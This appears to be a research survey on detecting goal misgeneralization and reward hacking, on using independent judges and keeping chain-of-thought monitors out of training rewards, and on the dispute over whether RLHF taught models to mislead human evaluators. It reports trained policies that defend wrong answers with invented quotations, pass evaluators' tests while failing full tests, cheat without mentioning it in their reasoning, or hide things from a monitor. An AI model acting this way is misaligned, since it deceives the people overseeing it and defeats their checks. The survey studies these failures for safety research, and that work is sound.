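A low score on the training reward isn't enough to show that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, because a model that breaks down completely also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore require that the agent still acts as if it is pursuing some goal. In a small grid world, they calculated how probable an agent's path was if it was seeking a goal and if it was following a fixed routine. When an agent walked to the place where its goal used to be, its path was about 8 million times as probable if it was seeking a goal. When an agent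 got stuck, a fixed routine explained its path better. The researchers acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term for any learning system. It applies when a model receives correct feedback and behaves well in training. In a new setting, the model keeps the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal. They count a model as capable of a task if a developer could quickly get it to do the task well through prompting or a little fine-tuning. The definition doesn't assume that the model represents a goal internally or wants anything.

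One of their examples uses Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the computer evaluated expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, by asking the user for the value of each unknown. When the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" The samples fit the rule "ask at least one question before answering" just as well as the rule "ask only for missing values." Because the samples were correct, the error can't have come from faulty feedback.

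InstructGPT, another of their examples, is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal as being helpful, truthful and harmless, and the misgeneralized goal as being informative even when this is harmful. But Ouyang and colleagues had told their labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking responses for training. If the reward model gives an informative, harmful answer a high score, then the reward was wrong and the policy did what it was trained to do. If the score is low, the policy failed to apply what the reward model had learned.

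Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction. A policy with a badly specified reward behaves in unintended ways that still score highly on that reward, whereas a policy that misgeneralizes scores poorly on it. To tell the two apart, a developer has to score the new responses with the training reward and compare the scores with judgments they trust, such as those of careful human readers.

| Training reward on new prompts | Trusted judgment | Likely explanation |
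|---|---|---|
| High | Bad | The reward is wrong about these responses |
| Low | Bad | The behaviour didn't carry over, and this is goal misgeneralization if the policy still acts capably |
| Low | Good | The reward penalises acceptable responses |

Real failures may belong in more than one row. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single system can have both problems, with an imperfect goal that also generalises badly.

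### The objective has to stay fixed

Matching the test reward to the training reward is less necessary than CoinRun suggests. In that game, the coin reward is correct wherever the coin lies, so the training reward and the intended objective are the same, but with a language model they can differ a great deal.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, even a simple reward became ambiguous. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the researchers cared about colour or shape, and the training levels didn't distinguish between them because the target was always a yellow diagonal line.

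A toxicity classifier will score any text, but its score for text unlike its training data may be as arbitrary as a rule for choosing between the gem and the red line. If a chatbot trained against the classifier gives polite but dangerous advice, that isn't evidence of goal misgeneralization, because the classifier never measured danger.

The intended objective, then, has to stay fixed between training and testing. The training reward is a good test for goal misgeneralization only if it measures that objective correctly, both on the responses it scored in training and on the new ones. Most off-the-shelf classifiers don't meet this condition, though a coin counter does. The developer should still record the training reward during the test because it helps to identify the cause of a failure, but it can't be the only evidence of whether a failure occurred.

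### Why the training reward is weak evidence

The argument against matching is that optimisation makes a score less informative. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

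J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the average reward that a policy earns. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress on the proxy but makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

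Hackability is much harder to avoid when policies act randomly, as language models do when they sample their answers. Suppose a dangerous answer is worth −10, a bland one 0 and a useful one 1, while a scorer gives them −1, 0 and 1. The scorer gets every pairwise comparison right. But a policy that writes useful answers three quarters of the time and dangerous ones otherwise has an average score of 0.5 and a true average of −1.75, while a policy that is always bland averages 0 on both. A scorer can therefore rank every pair of responses correctly and still be unsafe to optimise.

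Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If we allow every possible random policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Because the result covers policies that training may never find, a proxy can be hackable in theory and still work well with moderate optimisation. The researchers say their definition is conservative.

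For testing, the definition matters because it contains two reward functions. A developer who measures only the proxy can't observe the true reward falling.

### A thousand responses

Suppose that before training, a policy writes 1,000 responses, 200 of which are harmful. The training classifier flags 180 of the harmful ones. The developer then trains the policy in two separate runs, A and B, and tests each resulting policy with another 1,000 responses. For simplicity, we assume that the classifier and the other two judges in the table never flag a harmless response.

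| | Before training | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 200 | 20 | 120 |
| Flagged by the training classifier | 180 | 2 | 2 |
| Missed by the training classifier | 20 | 18 | 118 |
| Harm rate reported by the training classifier | 18.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Harm rate reported by a judge that catches half the misses | 19.0% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Harm rate reported by a judge with the same blind spot | 18.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

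Both runs score equally well on the training classifier, although run B's policy is six times as harmful as run A's. In run A, training removed most of the harm that the classifier could detect and left the harm it missed almost unchanged. In run B, much of the harm shifted into forms the classifier misses.

A developer can't use the classifier's accuracy before training to estimate how many responses are harmful afterwards. The classifier caught 90% of harmful responses before training, but it now misses 90% of those from run A and 98% of those from run B, because training removed the responses it could recognise. Dividing the two flagged responses from each run by 0.9 would give an estimate of about two harmful responses, when the true numbers are 20 and 120.

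The judge that catches half the misses underestimates the harm in both runs, but it shows that run B is much worse. The gap between this judge and the training classifier was 1.0 percentage point before training, 0.9 after run A, and 5.9 after run B. A growing gap is a warning that the policy may be exploiting the classifier. The final 6.1% alone would be less useful, since a judge with a stricter standard could give a high figure for any policy.

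*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. If the true reward depends on the number of harmful responses, run B is not an example of reward hacking by this definition, because it reduced them from 200 to 120. This threshold is clear, but it would let a developer describe run B as free of reward hacking even though its 118 misses result from training on the classifier's errors.

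Skalse and colleagues' definition can apply to part of the run. Suppose a checkpoint halfway through run B had 60 harmful responses, of which the classifier flagged 40. By the end, the classifier flagged only two, but the total number of harmful responses had risen to 120. The second half of training therefore improved the proxy and worsened the true reward. To detect this, the developer would have needed a second measure during training as well as at the end.

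### What a second judge needs

Using a different judge for the test isn't enough, because a judge that misses the same harms as the training classifier adds no evidence about them. This can happen even if the judge comes from another company and has a different architecture. Both may have learned from the same examples, or their labellers may have overlooked the same kind of harm.

The second judge's verdicts also have to track the harm the developer cares about. A judge that flags a random 10% of responses makes errors unrelated to the classifier's, but it flags about 10% in both runs, so it can't show which run is safer. A swearing detector doesn't track the relevant harm either if the developer is worried about dangerous medical advice.

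False alarms also weaken the comparison. If the better judge in the example also flagged 5% of harmless responses, it would flag 6.0% of all responses from run A and 10.5% from run B. Run B would still look worse, but its rate would be less than twice run A's. On smaller samples, chance could easily hide the difference.

Before training, a developer can check two judges for shared blind spots by giving both the same human-labelled responses and counting the misses they share. This check is worth doing, but its result may not hold after training. The 20 original misses might be a mixture of coded language, long stories and harmful advice that opens with a refusal. If run B pushed the policy towards harmful advice that opens with a refusal, nearly all 118 final misses could be of that kind. A second judge that caught half of the original 20 might then catch almost all of the 118 or almost none.

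Human readers can help here without labelling every response. The training classifier passes 998 responses in each run. If people read a random 100 of these from each run, they should find about two harmful responses from run A and about 12 from run B. They would have a 15% chance of finding none from run A, but practically no chance of finding none from run B.

### Why developers keep some detectors out of training

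A developer with a second judge that catches half the first classifier's misses could add that judge to the reward. Training would then reduce the harm that the judge detects, which may be a real improvement. However, the judge's scores would become weak evidence of safety, like the first classifier's, because the model would have been trained to score well on both. The developer would need a third judge to test the result. Developers who want an independent check therefore have to leave some detectors out of the reward.

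This matters especially for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering. A monitor can read this text and flag a plan to cheat. Suppose a grader also reads the text during training and lowers the reward for mentioning cheating. The policy can then earn more either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If the monitor flags nothing, the developer can't tell which the policy has learned.

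In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines still allow some detectors in the reward, since they also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. A grader can penalise the cheating it finds in a model's actions, while the reasoning remains available as a separate check.

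Developers can break this separation by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. Redwood, an outside safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability (how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing) and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. That is reassuring about those models, but a developer could reach such a conclusion only after noticing the mistake.

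Hiding the reasoning from graders also doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Lower prediction error in the pretrained model and some changes in architecture also made models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

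Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to make the chain of thought more monitorable by rewarding reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward requires neither labels nor a monitor, so a monitor's verdicts remain a more independent test of whether the method worked.

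A detector that never contributes to the reward can still lose some of its independence if the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints that are all as safe as the policy from run A, so that the second judge flags an average of 11 responses in 1,000. By luck alone, the best-looking checkpoint would probably have only about five flagged. If the developer releases that checkpoint and reports its score, the policy will look about twice as safe as it is. Testing the checkpoint again on new prompts would correct for the luck, but wouldn't help if it scored well because more of its harmful responses were of a kind the second judge misses.

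## What have tests with a second judge found?

### Human readers and Perspective

A developer who lowers a toxicity score wants people to find the text less toxic, so human readers are the obvious second judge. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared human judgments with Perspective's scores on text from a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used no reinforcement learning, so there was no training reward, but classifiers still decided which text the model learned from or produced.

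The researchers tried three methods, alone and in combination. The first removed web pages from the training data if Perspective scored them above a threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of the pages remained. The second had the model write up to four continuations and stop at the first that a different classifier scored below 0.01. The third, PPLM, adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote to steer it away from text that a small toxicity classifier would flag.

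In the automatic test, the model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scored them. With all three methods together, the share of prompts that produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 fell from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% for non-toxic prompts. Because Perspective had also filtered the training data, these figures alone couldn't show whether people would notice the difference.

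At least three people then judged whether each of 300 continuations per version of the model added to the toxicity of the prompt. They also found the detoxified versions less toxic, and versions with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower human scores, so the ranking of the methods held up reasonably well. But the annotators followed a lightly adapted copy of Perspective's labelling instructions, so they tested whether Perspective applied its definition correctly, rather than whether the definition covered every harm that matters. Their agreement was also modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48.

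People and Perspective parted ways over the highest scores. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic in the eyes of the annotators. Some of this is simple arithmetic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If a score s is accurate on that dataset, then in text of which a share π is toxic,

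chance that the text is toxic = s·π / (s·π + (1 − s)·(1 − π))

A score of 0.75 means a 75% chance that a text is toxic when half of all texts are toxic, a 25% chance when a tenth are, and about a 3% chance when a hundredth are. As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up more of the texts that still score above the threshold, even if the classifier is no worse than before.

Bias also contributed. Welbl and colleagues found that 30.2% of the continuations with toxicity scores above 0.5 from the model with the most strictly filtered training data contained the word "gay". They therefore doubted that human readers would find text with even lower scores less toxic.

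The more dangerous error is toxic text that the classifier gives a low toxicity score, because optimisation can encourage it. There was no sign of this problem in the average human ratings, which include low-scoring text. But choosing among four continuations moves a model by at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence, compared with 6 to 10 nats in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues. The human ratings are therefore good evidence about mild selection with a classifier but weaker evidence about PPO.

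### Side effects on text about and by minorities

Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At the strictest threshold, its loss on held-out web pages rose from 2.37 to 2.66, roughly the loss of an unfiltered model about a third the size. But the annotators' ratings of grammar, clarity and consistency changed little, by at most four percentage points.

Filtering raised the model's loss unevenly across groups. The original model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for text about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict and had the largest increase in loss. The original model already predicted tweets in African-American English less well than tweets in white-aligned English (losses of 5.53 and 4.77), and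 filtering widened the gap.

Human ratings did not confirm one of Perspective's findings about dialect. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective flagged at least one of the filtered model's continuations as toxic for 22% of the African-American English tweets and 14% of the others. People gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. These ratings show no clear gap, but with 100 samples per group, the test could have missed a modest one.

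Welbl and colleagues also explain why a change in loss can fail to reveal bias in a filter on the model's outputs. Suppose the filter lets every possible text through with a probability of at least ε. Each text then keeps at least a fraction ε of its original probability, so for a text of n tokens,

increase in loss per token ≤ −log(ε) / n

If ε is 1% and n is 100, the increase is at most 0.046. Small loss gaps between groups therefore don't rule out a serious bias. A filter that rejected 99% of all texts about women would hardly change the loss, although the model would almost stop producing such texts.

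### Swapping the evaluators

Automatic judges are cheaper than people, and researchers can use two of them, training a model on one judge's scores and testing it with the other, then swapping the roles. Plaut (2026) did this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks for an agent with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin without saying by how much, and the agent should check the medical records first.

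Two language models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, each scored 3,888 attempts at these tasks from 0 to 3, once for safety and once for helpfulness. Plaut paired attempts whose scores differed by at least two points and trained the agents on the pairs with DPO, so these scores replaced a training reward. GPT-5 mini then scored the agents trained on Qwen's scores, and vice versa. Each test used 72 tasks held out from that agent's training, and Plaut repeated the procedure with three random splits.

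Safety training greatly improved safety according to the evaluator that had not supplied the pairs. The agents had therefore learned something that both evaluators recognised, beyond the quirks of one. Plaut then trained these agents for helpfulness and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

persistence = [safety(S then H) − safety(H)] / [safety(S) − safety(H)]

Here S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. For example, if an agent's invented scores are 2.50 after safety training, 1.00 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.26 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence is (2.26 − 1.00) / (2.50 − 1.00), or 84%. The study's actual figure was also 84%. Without a second judge, researchers could have mistaken a lasting habit of pleasing the training evaluator for lasting safety.

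Averaging over both directions keeps a difference in strictness between the evaluators from favouring one training method over another. But the average doesn't show how far each agent had learned to suit its own evaluator, which would require comparing both evaluators' scores for the same agent. The evaluators were models from different companies, but they were less independent than that suggests because both used the same scoring instructions and the same list of potential risks for each task. Both could easily miss a danger that wasn't on the list.

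Measuring helpfulness as well as safety was as informative as using a second evaluator. Across all the training methods, safer agents were less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). The definitions alone didn't force this trade-off, because Plaut had removed references to safety from the helpfulness instructions and the two scores were almost unrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01). Some attempts in the data scored well on both measures, typically by gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but even training on the average of the two scores did not lead agents to adopt this approach.

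### A guarantee from the training judge

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, take the opposite approach to Plaut and use the training judge for the safety test. They fit a reward model to human comparisons of helpfulness and a second network, the cost model, to human comparisons of harmfulness. The policy maximises the reward while a constraint limits its average cost. It then answers prompts set aside for a final test, and the cost model scores the answers. With m answers, the test calculates

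upper bound = mean cost + t · (standard deviation of cost / √m)

where t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

If the mean cost is −0.30 and the standard deviation is 2, the bound with 400 answers is −0.14 and the policy passes. With 100 answers, the bound is +0.03 and the policy fails, although its mean cost is the same. This protects developers from releasing a policy whose low mean cost on a small sample was due to chance. The method also makes the training constraint pessimistic so that fewer policies fail the final test.

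Scoring more answers makes the estimate of the cost model's average score more precise, but it can't correct the cost model's errors. If training has pushed the policy into harmful answers that the cost model rates as harmless, the policy passes with high confidence. Among the four kinds of test described earlier, this one uses the same scorer and similar prompts. The constraint also applies to an average, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. If 5% of answers have a cost of +5 and the rest have a cost of −1, the mean is −0.70.

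Another difficulty is that the cost model's zero point is arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues train it with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Safe RLHF, the earlier method they build on, added terms that pushed harmful answers' costs up and harmless ones' down. A developer using the newer method therefore has to calibrate the cost limit, using answers that people have labelled as acceptable or harmful, before passing the test means much.

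The statistical guarantee would be more useful if it were based on human judgment instead of the cost model. If people read 400 randomly chosen answers and found none harmful, the developer could be 95% confident that those readers would find harm in less than about 0.75% of answers to such prompts. Human review would be more expensive than running the cost model.

Mukobi and colleagues found that their method, SuperHF, obtained more reward than PPO with policies of about 7 billion parameters, but GPT-4 graded the two methods' answers as about equal in quality. Judged by reward alone, SuperHF would have seemed to write better answers. GPT-4 may have missed a small improvement, but its grades give no reason to assume that one existed. SuperHF still had a practical advantage because PPO was far less reliable, with 37% of its runs diverging in a test of different training settings.

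### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Human raters are a poor second judge if training has made errors harder for them to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing the training reward, human judgments of the trained policy's answers, and the correct answers. Without the correct answers, they could not have distinguished better answers from more convincing ones.

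In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated people's assessments of such arguments and a general one that learned from users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and received a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

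For the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against the story, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which answers came from the trained policy. The table compares the policies before and after RLHF. Its last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong.

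| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

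Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The policies had learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented quotations. One program from the trained policy passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests, while the original policy's program passed 58.3% and failed the evaluator's first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

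Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had been almost perfect at identifying bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy. A second judge that works on planted failures may therefore miss those that emerge in training.

### The missing story

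In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. That input was not enough to determine whether a quotation was real or the answer correct, so the reward models could do no better than reward fluent arguments.

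The policy was in nearly as bad a position, because the code cut its input to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward model, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B to 88.5% of questions before PPO.

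They then repeated the general-reward experiment with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. This required Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts than Llama 2. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

A further run used the new model and prompts, but again without the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the new model or prompts must have helped remove it, and the missing story can't fully explain the original result.

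In correspondence that Chandna and colleagues describe, Wen and colleagues said that the flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Wen pointed to earlier research in which human judges hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the paper never explained the restriction. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's input without the story. But it also omits the story from the policy's input, although the policy saw part of it, so a reader could hardly have guessed what the omission meant.

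The defence is strongest when it describes what can happen under weak supervision. A company might well pay people to approve summaries of documents they have no time to read. In this experiment, though, the evaluators had the story in front of them, and the reward models that stood in for them were less accurate at judging answers. A developer who checked whether the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones would probably have noticed the problem before training.

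Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would no longer be misled. They also reran only one of the three settings. The programming result is harder to dismiss, because its reward correlated with human evaluations almost as strongly as human evaluations correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). But the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could encourage dense programs, which Wen and colleagues reported as one of the ways the policy misled people.

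### What a faulty reward does to the claim

Wen and colleagues also trained policies using correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than it did after training on the original rewards. This suggests that the original rewards, rather than PPO itself, caused the policies to mislead evaluators. It supports part of the critics' case, since they also blame the reward.

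The main disagreement is about how representative that reward was. Suppose a reward model's score is an argument's persuasiveness plus c times its correctness. Without the story, c is close to 0, so a wrong answer with a persuasiveness of 0.8 outscores a right one with 0.6. With the story, c might be 0.5, and the right answer would outscore the wrong one, 1.1 to 0.8. Both runs would use RLHF with PPO, but the first would reward misleading arguments and the second would mostly reward correct ones.

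The experiment therefore supports the claim that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when its reward can't detect errors. It doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF usually does so, or how large the effect would be. To establish either, the result would have to hold with several reward models that developers might reasonably use. Chandna and colleagues accept the underlying worry. They point out that optimising for feedback from a product's users has already led to misleading behaviour in real systems, and they distinguish this from the annotator feedback that Wen and colleagues meant to study. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue more generally that many studies of human-like misalignment need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

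### When the judge changes or disappears

A test can also go wrong because the judge changes between studies. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free, fast service. It eventually covered 18 languages and, at its peak, handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data.

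Researchers adopted Perspective partly so they could compare their results with those of others who used it. Jigsaw retrained it repeatedly, which made sense for moderating comments because slurs and coded language change, but the retraining made comparisons over time less reliable. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues ran the rescoring experiment that roughly halved the number of prompts counted as toxic in RealToxicityPrompts. They also rescored the toxicity results in HELM, a public benchmark of language models, which changed the ranking of its 37 models.

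Suppose a paper from 2021 reports toxic output for 12% of prompts, and a paper from 2024 reports 8% for a new model. If the update affected outputs as much as it affected those prompts, the old model would have scored about 6% in 2024, making the new model more toxic. A fair comparison requires scoring both models' saved outputs with the same version, preferably on the same day. Comparisons within a single experiment are much safer. For example, an update since 2023 doesn't invalidate Wu and colleagues' finding that rewards for each sentence worked better than one reward per response, as long as the same version scored both policies.

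Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat a training run that used it as the reward, or use it to score a new model for comparison with older published results. Researchers will still be able to compare old and new models with another judge if the old outputs were saved, but many papers report only the scores.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A researcher can run a replacement classifier on the same texts and see where it disagrees with Perspective. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so researchers must still obtain each dataset, and some records from online platforms may no longer be available. The scores date from near the end of the service. Researchers can't use them to recover the scores that an earlier version gave or to score text generated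 by a new policy.

Hartmann and colleagues see no ready replacement for Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so the model could change without notice, as Perspective did. With Llama Guard, researchers can keep a fixed copy of the model and write their own definition of harm in the prompt. But changing the prompt changes the judge, so they would have to save the exact prompt along with the model for anyone to repeat the test.

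Even a stable version of Perspective would have created a further problem, because developers used it both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on the rest. If it wrongly flagged harmless text about gay people, the filtered model would write less of that text and score better as a result. Welbl and colleagues could detect this kind of damage because they also used human readers and measured how well the model predicted text about different groups. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.
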